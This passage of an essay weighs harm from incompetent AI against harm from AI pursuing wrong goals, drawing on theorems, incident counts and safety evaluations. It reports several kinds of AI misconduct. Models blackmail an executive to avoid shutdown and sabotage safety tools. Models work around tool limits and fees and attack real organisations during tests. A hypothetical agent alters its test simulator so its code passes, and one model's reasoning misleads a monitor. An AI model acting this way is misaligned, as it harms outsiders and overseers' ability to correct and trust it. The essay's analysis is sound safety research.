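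## Why pursuit of a wrong goal is said to have no such limit

When a program fails for lack of skill, its deployers have usually set limits on what it can access and how soon somebody can stop it. People who consider wrong-goal pursuit worse argue that a skilful system can change both. If a spending limit or an engineer with an off switch stands in the way of its goal, a system that plans well enough may find a way around them.

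The purchasing program that misreads price lists can lose no more than the $50,000 in its account. A second program reads every list correctly but has learned to place as many orders as it can, whether or not the company needs the goods. An empty account would stop it, so it applies to the bank for more credit. It also keeps each order below the amount that needs a signature, because a manager who noticed a strange invoice would stop it. If the bank lends it another $500,000 and nobody looks closely for a day, the company can lose $550,000. In the harm formula, the program's own actions have raised C elevenfold and lengthened T.

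This program can pursue money and its own survival without valuing either, because both help it to place orders, as they would help with most other goals. This idea is known as *instrumental convergence*. But the program must know about the limit and have some way to change it. The program that misreads prices doesn't detect that its balance is running out, and couldn't write a loan application if it did.

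The argument also depends on the goal. The agent that ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level had no use for more resources once it got there. A wrong goal is most dangerous when more money, time or access would always help the system achieve it a little more fully. Even then, some limits are harder to remove than others. A program might find a password or talk a clerk into approving a payment, but it couldn't refuel a missile in flight, however skilled it was.

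### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical counterpart to Langosco and colleagues' remark that a skilful system can reach arbitrarily bad states. They describe a robot that changes the world on a human's behalf. The human's utility, U, rises with each of several attributes of the world, but the robot's proxy objective includes only some of them, because nobody can list everything that matters.

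Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they reward the system only for revenue and engagement. But users have limited attention, and after a while the system can raise those two only by sacrificing the others. The designers' utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Choosing a different pair of attributes to reward doesn't prevent the eventual loss.

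The general result is their Theorem 2. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states of the world s are possible, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. (This C is a function, unlike the C in the harm formula.) The theorem concerns the states that are both possible and at least as good as some level u:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

Suppose that this set is compact for every u, meaning that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Then every utility level, however low, has a corresponding floor for the neglected attributes. If even one of them can fall below that floor, a robot that maximizes its proxy will eventually bring utility down to that level or lower. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

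### The theorem in numbers

A small case shows what the conditions do. Let utility be the sum of four attributes, U = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄, and let the constraint be

e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃ + e^s₄ ≤ 4.

All four attributes start at 0, which is the best possible state. Since e⁰ = 1, this leaves no slack in the constraint. The robot's proxy is s₁ + s₂, which omits the other two attributes, and those can fall no lower than b.

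The set is compact here. No attribute can rise above ln 4 (about 1.39), so if one falls far enough, the other three cannot make up for it and utility drops below u.

The robot gets its highest score by lowering s₃ and s₄ to b and dividing what this frees equally between s₁ and s₂. Each of those rises to ln(2 − e^b), so that

U = 2 ln(2 − e^b) + 2b.

| Floor b | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
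| −1 | 0.98 | −1.02 |
| −2 | 1.25 | −2.75 |
| −5 | 1.38 | −8.62 |
| −10 | 1.39 | −18.61 |

Lowering the floor from −1 to −10 raises the robot's score by about 0.4 points and lowers the human's by more than 17. The robot makes the trade anyway because its objective gives the neglected attributes no weight.

The trade is so bad because each further cut to s₃ or s₄ frees less than the one before. If the constraint were s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ ≤ 0 instead, every point taken from a neglected attribute would add a point to the proxy, and utility would stay at 0 however low the floor was. In that case the set is not compact, and a loss is no longer guaranteed.

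With a floor of −10, most of the damage comes from the last tenth of the proxy score, which only a very good optimizer would reach. A robot that wasted nothing but stopped at 90% of the highest possible score would leave utility at about −2.8.

The harm is therefore "arbitrary" only if the neglected attributes can fall arbitrarily low. Any fixed floor on them limits the harm. For example, if users leave a website once they dislike it enough, the site can do only so much harm to each of them. The floor also limits the harm an incompetent robot can do, but if such a robot blundered until all four attributes had sunk to −10, utility would be −40, which is worse than anything the skilful robot does. The theorem shows that a skilful robot with an incomplete goal reliably heads for a bad state, not that skill makes a worse state possible. A blundering robot would need bad luck or a dangerous setting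 to reach a bad state.

### What happens when people can step in

The theorem assumes that the human never changes the robot's goal after setting it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a human who can switch the robot off or give it a new proxy goal at regular intervals. Loss is then no longer guaranteed, since the human can at least switch the robot off before it acts.

To get some benefit from the robot, the human should reward the attributes that add the most utility relative to how much of the constraint they use up. In the numerical example, these are always the attributes with the lowest values. As those values rise, the human switches the reward to whichever attributes are now lowest. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. Knight Capital's software traded far too fast to meet the second condition, whatever its goal.

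Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder the human's ability to adjust its goal. Their model assumes this, since the robot always stops when it receives the "off" signal. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a robot to resist being switched off. The reason has to come from the separate argument that a capable system would treat the off switch as an obstacle. If that argument is right, the human can't rely on adjusting the robot's goal, which is the remedy the more hopeful half of the paper depends on.

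### How much a safe goal would have to contain

A designer might try to avoid the problem by giving a system an objective that at least roughly covers everything that matters. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, work out how much information about people's wishes such an objective would need. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. Under their conditions, they write, catastrophe comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence".

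They define catastrophe by comparing two cases of ignorance. The first is an *uninformed policy*, a way of acting that reflects no information about the environment or what people want, such as the output of an untrained neural network. The best such policy earns an average reward of V₀. The second is an agent that knows its environment perfectly but maximizes a reward function unrelated to what people want. With the best such function, the agent earns an average reward of V̄.

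Marklund and colleagues illustrate the difference with a humanoid robot. If an untrained network controls the robot's joints, the robot will probably fall over and lie there. If a superintelligent robot maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images, it may rearrange the world until the images score highly, and the world may then look nothing like the one we know. They therefore expect V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be much higher. A result is catastrophic if its value is below a safety threshold, V†, which lies between the two.

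Their main theorem gives a minimum for I, the number of bits of information about people's wishes that an objective must contain if a highly capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

I ≥ (1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))]

Here q is V̄ plus half a standard deviation, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. The part in brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. The agent may not be able to reach a particular safe outcome, so the objective has to contain a long list of alternatives.

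Suppose that V† is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a billion. The part in brackets comes to about 2.3 bits, so the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. If people supplied these by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice would provide at most one bit, so they would have to make at least 2.3 billion choices. That would be a huge effort, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could perhaps manage it.

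Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. Describing a single safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative, so whether a safe objective is merely hard to specify or infeasible depends on how rare safe outcomes actually are.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning how bad one blackout would be reveals nothing about another. People and AI systems generalise better than that. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would usually remain enormous, though they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

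As in the numerical example, the harm is limited, because every reward in the model lies between −1 and 1. "Catastrophe" therefore means falling below a threshold rather than losing without limit.

### Limiting an agent's skill

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". They penalise the agent for straying from the best uninformed policies, so it pursues its objective only gently. However little information the designer can supply about people's wishes, some combination of objective and penalty strength then does better than V₀, provided only that some of the best uninformed policies might turn out better than others.

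The result shows that such a setting exists, but not how to find it or how large the improvement would be. Developers already do something similar when they stop training early or keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself. Both methods limit what the system can achieve as well as the harm it can do.

Skill in this result is a single scale from random behaviour to perfect planning, much as Mikulik treated capability as a single axis. That scale can't represent a partial failure, such as an agent that plans excellently but misreads one sensor. This agent is neither an uninformed policy nor a perfect optimizer of a flawed objective, so the theorems give little basis for predicting what it will do.

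### The coding agent on the power grid

Marklund and colleagues apply their model to a hypothetical AI agent that maintains an electricity company's software. Its objective rewards few outages and passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and protective equipment shuts something down, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

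The system shifted one of its own limits when it changed the simulator, because the company would have discovered the danger through the tests. An incompetent agent might loosen a threshold by accident, but it would be unlikely to also make a matching change to the simulator.

In the same example, an agent that acts at random does little harm. Marklund and colleagues write that it would need "significant competence" even to get a code change accepted. That is an assumption about how the company reviews code, and the theorems don't establish it.

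Suppose an agent makes 100 random changes a day and one in 1,000 would be dangerous. If reviewers miss only one in 10,000 dangerous changes, one will reach the grid about every 270 years. If the same agent, no less competent, can write directly to the grid, one will reach it about every ten days.

Direct access would not disprove the main theorem. V₀ is the value of the *best* uninformed policy, and always doing nothing is one such policy. If doing nothing is safe, V₀ stays high even when random commands could black out a city, and a capable agent would still need as much information as before. But the broader claim that random behaviour is safe would be false. Marklund and colleagues say they usually have in mind settings where all uninformed policies are equally good, and a grid that executes every command immediately is not one of them.

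The claim that an idle agent is harmless depends on the company's staff still running the grid as they did before the agent. An agent that had replaced the alarm system in FirstEnergy's control room could have contributed to the 2003 blackout by staying idle.

### Simulated resistance

The theorems describe an ideal optimizer, so experiments are needed to show whether real systems treat limits as obstacles. Early evidence came largely from games and other toy settings, and Marklund and colleagues note that most examples of systems exploiting flaws in their objectives were benign. More recent tests put language models in simulated workplaces.

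In 2025 Anthropic tested models in fictional companies where they could read email and act on what they found. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios. It was most likely to do so when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. In one run it read emails suggesting it would be shut down, then threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The model used what it knew to influence a person who could stop it, as the argument about obstacles predicts.

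In *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, International Business Times UK describes a later Anthropic experiment in which an experimental model sabotaged safety tools although nobody had trained or told it to.

People disagree about how much such tests reveal about real workplaces. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) quotes Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, as saying that researchers can arrange scenarios to produce a particular result. Shenk also thinks Anthropic has an incentive to present language models as dangerous. Both points are fair, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. But Anthropic's model misbehaved more when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested, which makes it less likely that the model was only role-playing.

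Anthropic now blames the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, and says that newer models no longer do it, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is right, the behaviour came at least partly from the training text and did not follow automatically from planning well. But Anthropic also describes newer simulations in which models still acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or steer a human colleague.

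### Restrictions that models have worked around

In 2026 models also worked around restrictions outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or bypassed limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping.

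The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model had been asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. A spam filter limited the harm long before anyone knew there was a problem, because the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, 81 days later.

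The tip is doubtful evidence of a wrong goal, because Haiku was carrying out the task it had been given and may not have understood what submitting the form could lead to. The cases where Claude got around a fee or a tool's limits fit the argument about obstacles better, because in those cases the restriction blocked the model's task.

More serious incidents had come to light in July, when Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. By the time Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September, it knew of four such incidents. In each, the models had to retrieve a piece of hidden information from a fictional network. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected, and they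 attacked real organisations.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* stresses that no model had decided to break out. People had left the connection open. That is a good reason not to call these incidents escapes, but it doesn't explain why the models carried on once there were signs that the systems were real.

Anthropic first thought the incidents were mainly operational failures, because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. If they did believe it, they had misjudged their surroundings, which would be a capability failure. The company later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. To check, it reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. The same kind of experiment could help settle the PocketOS case.

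Clearer signs that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what Claude Mythos 5 did, although they made it more likely to acknowledge that people might be harmed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus went ahead far less often. An unreleased Anthropic model had stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns.

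On this evidence, Opus's behavior was more like a mistake, while Mythos put its task above possible harm to outsiders, a tendency Anthropic calls "recklessness". But Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

The models had therefore extended what they could reach, as the argument about obstacles predicts, but had not tried to stop people from intervening. Nobody intervened for a long time anyway, because nobody was looking in the right place. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, and Anthropic did not identify one January incident until August.

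In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported something similar from its tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

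That rate can't be applied to ordinary use. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million of its own transcripts and found the four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as severe. But this isn't a fair estimate of the model's tendencies either, because most of those transcripts did not come from cybersecurity tests with an open connection. This difference in conditions is the main reason the two figures are so far apart.

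Training seems to help. When Anthropic recreated part of the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. They did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test may not predict how they would act in a real system.

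Outside safeguards would probably have helped more. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found that the cybersecurity filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. Those filters are a limit that the models had no evident way to change.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, looking for sabotage or extreme recklessness, did worse as a safeguard. In Anthropic's tests, they would have caught two of the three incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic found no attempt to deceive the monitor. Apparently, a model that argues well can delay its own discovery without trying to, and an incompetent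 model would be less likely to do this.

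## Whether the setting really limits the harm of incompetence

In 2018, Paul Christiano distinguished between benign and malign failures. Benign failures roughly correspond to capability failures, and malign failures to the pursuit of wrong goals. In a benign failure, a system may act erratically, or an attacker may exploit it.

Christiano accepted that benign failures could threaten humanity's existence in a high-stakes situation, just as human incompetence could. He compared them to security flaws, which create openings for destruction but don't consistently work against what people value. Malign failures do consistently work against what people value, and he thought they threatened humanity even without any other destructive technology or dangerous situation.

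On this view, incompetent systems can cause accidents, but the setting limits the harm they do, whereas it doesn't reliably limit a competent system with a wrong goal. The Patriot shootdowns and the 737 MAX crashes are consistent with this view, because people had given control of missiles and airliners to software that could misread a signal.

Christiano admitted that the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a system guesses what a person wants and then searches every possible strategy for the one that best fits its guess. If the guess is slightly wrong, the search will favour strategies that exploit the error. A lack of skill at guessing then leads the system to pursue a wrong goal competently. The setting can therefore limit the harm from a mistake only if no powerful search is exploiting that mistake.

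### Harm beyond the deployer

A system's failure can harm people outside the company that deployed it, though companies tend to think of the limit on harm as what they themselves could lose. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed other people's computers, and the 2003 blackout reached cities that had never bought power from FirstEnergy.

The best answer is that the setting includes everyone who depends on the system, so the harm still has a limit, though a higher one. That is correct, but this limit is much less useful because it is harder to work out. A company can look up its bank balance, but the limit on a cascade depends on thousands of decisions by firms that may not know of each other.

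The deployer also has too little reason to prevent such harm. Suppose a failure of payroll software would cost its maker $2 million and delay 200,000 people's wages by a few days, at an average cost of $30 each. The total harm is $8 million, but the maker would save only $2 million by preventing it.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, proposes the familiar remedy of regulation, which can force companies to bear the costs of neglecting safety. American meatpackers, steamboat owners and clothing factories once neglected safety because other people bore those costs. The essay allows for an exception where the deployer is enormous. If one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device and began destroying data, the company eventually going out of business would be little consolation.

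### Limits that people keep raising

A limit on harm works only while people keep it in place, and they tend to give a system more authority as it improves. Suppose a purchasing agent makes half as many serious errors each year as the year before, while its owners triple its spending limit every year. After four years it makes one-sixteenth as many serious errors, but each can cost 81 times as much. If every serious error costs the full amount, the expected annual loss is about five times what it was at the start, even though the agent is far more competent.

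Competition encourages this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies expect early adoption to bring a lasting advantage, and that they may cut back on safeguards such as restricted permissions when these are costly. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the 737 MAX as an example of the same pressure, since Boeing developed it in a hurry to compete with an Airbus aircraft.

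Defenders can answer that people raised the limit and can lower it again. A merely incompetent system does nothing to raise its own limit or to stop anyone from lowering it. For example, California took Cruise's driverless cars off its roads by suspending a permit.

But lowering the limit becomes harder once an organisation depends on the system and the staff who used to do the work have left. Arnold and Toner note that airlines and stock exchanges still rely on COBOL, a programming language from 1960, and suggest that machine-learning models from 2020 could also still be in use decades later. So the harm an incompetent system can do today may be a poor guide to the harm it could do in ten years.

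### When the limit is everything

Arnold and Toner also tell a fictional story about an American missile-defence system. Unusual weather over the Bering Strait produces a glare on the horizon. The system misidentifies the glare as missile launches and automatically fires purely defensive interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike.

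The harm in this story has a limit, but that limit is a nuclear war. Christiano's distinction allows for this, since missile defence is about as high-stakes as a situation can be. His defenders can add that the remedy is straightforward. If the interceptors had needed an officer's approval to fire, the system's error would only have put a false alarm on a screen. A capable system with the goal of firing the interceptors might get around this safeguard by deceiving the officer.

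Until somebody removes the automatic firing, though, the more dangerous of the two failures is the one more likely to start the war. That could easily be incompetence, because every sensor makes errors.

### Wrong goals have limits too

The comparison can also be unfair to incompetent systems, because it tends to put an ordinary system that makes mistakes up against a brilliant one with a wrong goal. A system can have a wrong goal without being brilliant. The agent that ignored the coin had a wrong goal, and it could only run to the end of a video game level.

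The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for people to lose control of an AI system. The system must be capable enough to undermine human control, it must tend to use its capabilities that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. A system with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Much the same features limit the harm of incompetence.

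The report refers to settings where systems "have or can gain" access. A chatbot that talks an employee into giving it a password, for example, gains more access than its permissions allow. The comparison between wrong goals and missing skills therefore applies only to systems capable enough to change their own limits. In less capable systems, a wrong goal isn't necessarily worse than a missing skill.

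People disagree about whether outside limits would hold against more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but think people can stop capable systems from acquiring power. They suggest audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", the security principle of giving a system only the access its task needs. The AI Futures Project's reply to their essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that such control is not enough unless the systems also have the right goals. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents partly support both views. The models attacked real organisations, but they could do so only because someone had left an internet connection open.

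### Frequent small harms and one large one

Even if the worst case of incompetence is milder, accidents could do more harm in total because they happen so often. People usually compare the two by *expected harm*, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

Suppose that AI systems' lack of skill kills 1,000 people a year, and that a catastrophe caused by an AI with a wrong goal would kill all 8 billion people alive. Both numbers are invented. The comparison then depends on the chance of the catastrophe:

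| Chance of catastrophe per year | Expected deaths per year | Compared with 1,000 deaths from accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | Accidents are 125 times worse |
| 1 in 8 million | 1,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | The catastrophe is 8 times worse |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | The catastrophe is 800 times worse |

Two people could agree about every accident on record and still reach opposite conclusions, because one puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion and the other puts it at one in 10,000. They have no record of past catastrophes to check their estimates against. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be.

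The calculation also puts a limit on the harm by treating it as 8 billion deaths. If the harm were infinite, any chance of it above zero would outweigh all the accidents in the world, and nobody would need to estimate anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to assigning such a catastrophe a probability as we do for other risks. They call it a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but only because they had not yet measured its path well enough. A 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because further observation is unlikely to show whether the war will happen.

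The distinction is useful, but it doesn't justify ignoring a speculative risk. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is zero, and sees a 10% chance that it is one in 100,000 a year, should use the average, one in a million a year. By the table, that is 8,000 expected deaths a year. The astronomers kept measuring the asteroid even though it would probably miss. The AI Futures Project also argues against setting aside speculative risks as a category.

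Incompetence can also cause rare catastrophes, which the figure of 1,000 deaths leaves out. If a faulty warning system had a one-in-100,000 chance each year of starting a war that killed 400 million people, that would add 4,000 expected deaths a year. Most of the expected harm of incompetence would then come from an event that has never happened either. The chance at which the two sides are equal would rise to one in 1.6 million.

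Working on the smaller expected harm is sometimes better, because the same money can prevent a larger share of it. Suppose a budget could prevent 5% of the ordinary accidents, saving 50 lives a year. If the chance of the wrong-goal catastrophe is one in a million and the same money would reduce that chance by a thousandth, it would save eight expected lives. Preventing accidents would then be the better choice, although the catastrophe has eight times the expected harm. But if the money could reduce the chance of catastrophe by a hundredth, it would save 80 expected lives, and preventing the catastrophe would be better. Nobody has a reliable figure for that reduction either.

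### Are incompetent systems kept out of dangerous jobs?

Organisations test systems before trusting them, which is one reason to expect few serious accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a system would have to perform reliably in less critical work long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot sent to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

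The essay uses this argument against the fear of wrong goals, but it should work even better against the fear of incompetence. A capable system with a wrong goal might behave well just to pass a test, which an incompetent system can't do.

Self-driving cars are the essay's main example. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader. Cruise took more risks, lost its permit and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause both failures. That is plausible, but the market removed the less safe systems only after they had harmed members of the public. Cruise lost its permit after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street, and Uber sold its unit after one of its cars killed someone.

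Raji and colleagues give many examples of broken systems that no test kept out of use. They started with more than 800 incidents and controversies in a crowdsourced collection and narrowed these down to 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a product sold as AI or as "data-driven" did harm because the technology failed. They sorted the causes into four groups. In each, testing can fail for a different reason:

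| Group | Example | Why testing did not keep it out |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Software that predicts crime | Nobody has accurate data on when and where crimes happen, so nobody can check the predictions |
| Engineering failures | Idaho's formula for disability assistance | The state's team built it on corrupt data, and outsiders could not examine it until a court ordered its disclosure |
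| Failures after deployment | Face recognition used by Las Vegas police | Police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's searches |
| Communication failures | Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition | Amazon promoted confidence thresholds of 80% or 85%, then said that police should use 95% or 99% |

In some cases, testing exposed the system's incompetence and people ignored the result. New York's transit authority continued its face recognition programme after a trial with a reported error rate of 100%.

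Britain's Home Office made a similar mistake with voice recognition. In 2015 a testing company used the technology to find people who had hired someone else to take their English exam. The company labelled 97% of the UK tests suspicious, including 58% of all the UK tests that it labelled invalid. Those numbers alone should have raised doubts about the tool. But the Home Office had no staff who could check the results, and it began cancelling the visas of people with invalid results. Experts later estimated error rates from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the roughly 33,900 invalid results, the company wrongly labelled between about 340 and 10,200 tests invalid.

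In Michigan, a system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

The people harmed in these cases were not the customers. A store will soon replace a robot that keeps getting arrested, but someone claiming unemployment benefit can't switch to a state with better software. Testing and market pressure work best when the buyer suffers from the failure and can see what caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this for social media, where harm is so hard to trace to a particular product that neither the market nor regulators have done much about it.

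Defenders of the argument can fairly say that a collection of failures doesn't show how many bad systems testing stopped. They can add that organisations test more strictly when lives are at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of aviation, where regulators have held AI to existing safety standards. The 737 MAX shows that even strict certification can miss a fatal flaw, though accidents like it are rare.

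Testing also changes which failures remain. It is good at catching systems that break down completely, such as a car that can't find the road, and the self-limiting claim is most nearly true of those systems. The systems that pass are mostly competent, and when they fail, it is usually in one skill or in a situation nobody tested. By then people trust them and have given them something important to control. Testing may therefore greatly reduce the number of accidents while leaving failures that are less likely to be self-limiting.

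### What the incident counts show

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up about 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD, which keeps a separate count, recorded 435 in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

These figures are weak evidence about incompetence. They mix operational failures with deliberate misuse (Help Net Security). The AI Incident Database also relies on volunteers who collect media reports (Booth 2026, TIME), so it misses anything journalists don't cover. Its editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, but Atherton (2026), who compiled the summary for that period, warns that some were old cases and that clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to investigate.

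Even a perfect count of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming less safe. If the use of AI doubled in 2025, a 55% increase in incidents would mean that incidents per use fell by about 22%. The counts show that harmful systems still get through testing, but not what share of all systems they make up.

The cases collected by Raji and colleagues have a similar limitation. They are good evidence that incompetent systems are deployed where they do serious harm, but not of how often this happens. Raji and colleagues also used the cases to argue that the fear of losing control of AI was "extremely premature", because an AI can't work too well if it doesn't work at all. That argument was more persuasive in 2022 than it is now. By 2026, AI models were skilled enough to attack real organisations during a test, and some of the same models had apparently misjudged where they were.

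### Do capability failures fade as systems grow?

A commenter on *2-D Robustness* suggested that "we might" expect capability failures to go away as systems grow, while alignment failures get worse. This was a conjecture, not a finding. If it is right, some problems of incompetence will go away without work aimed at them.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, provide some of the best evidence on the first half. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

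Accuracy rose a lot over the two years, but reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately in the airline tasks and barely at all in the research tasks. The agents handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when someone merely reworded the request. Larger models were often less consistent from run to run than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

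This sounds like strong evidence against the commenter, but it depends on what "reliability" means. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measured it separately from accuracy. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task gets a consistency score of

(2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds once in five runs scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. One that succeeds four times in five also scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, though it fails only a quarter as often. So the number of failures can fall a lot while the score stays flat. A flat score does show that the remaining failures are hard to predict, which matters because people can't easily guard against a failure they don't expect.

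In the airline tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules, such as the rule against changing a booking without authorisation. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. These results support the commenter, but another language model judged the violations, and 26 tasks are too few to reveal rare disasters.

The first half of the commenter's argument is therefore partly right about failures per task, but it is less clear that the total number of failures will fall. If failures per task become ten times rarer and people use agents for a hundred times as many tasks, there will be ten times as many failures.

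The evidence for the second half is also mixed. Hadshar cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that when designers gave agents a flawed goal, more capable agents strayed further from what the designers wanted. Sometimes the change was sudden, which would make it hard to predict. Another study found that larger language models were more likely to flatter users and to express a wish to avoid being shut down. But these findings date from 2022, and Hadshar treats them as tentative. In Anthropic's more recent simulations, newer models were less often willing to take severely harmful actions than the model before them.

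How a model fails depends on its training as well as its size, and developers change the training with each new model. They have strong commercial reasons to reduce mistakes that annoy customers. They have reasons to correct wrong goals too, but they have to find them first, and a capable model's wrong goal may be harder to find. This is probably the best argument for expecting training to reduce mistakes more than wrong goals.

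### The case for putting accidents first

Arnold and Toner argue for working on AI accidents now, because accidents are already happening and companies and armed forces are building fragile systems into hospitals, power plants and weapons. AI will also be in far more places than space shuttles or nuclear reactors ever were, so there will be more opportunities for something to go wrong. They warn that if governments wait until AI is everywhere before studying the problem, it will be too late.

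Their brief lists five things that make serious accidents more likely: competitive pressure, complex surroundings, systems too fast for people to intervene, untrained or distracted users, and many copies of the same system. These are mostly features of the setting, and none measures the AI's skill, which supports the view that the setting determines how much harm a failure does. Governments can also work on the setting without waiting for better AI. The brief recommends sharing information about accidents and near misses, as aviation does, and creating a national facility for testing AI systems.

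But Arnold and Toner's "accidents" include wrong goals. In one of their fictional scenarios, managers at a chip factory tell an AI to minimise unplanned stoppages on the packaging line. The AI overheats the factory's most expensive machines so that there are no chips to package and therefore no stoppages. This is wrong-goal pursuit, because the AI does exactly what the managers asked. The brief is a good argument for preventing both kinds of accident before they become common, but it doesn't rank incompetence above wrong goals.

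Narayanan and Kapoor give a low rank to catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals, which they consider by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They think developers and deployers will have good reasons to prevent most accidents, with regulation to fill the gaps. They worry more about inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of social trust than about accidents. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, so their optimism about accidents doesn't cover the setting where incompetence could do the most harm.

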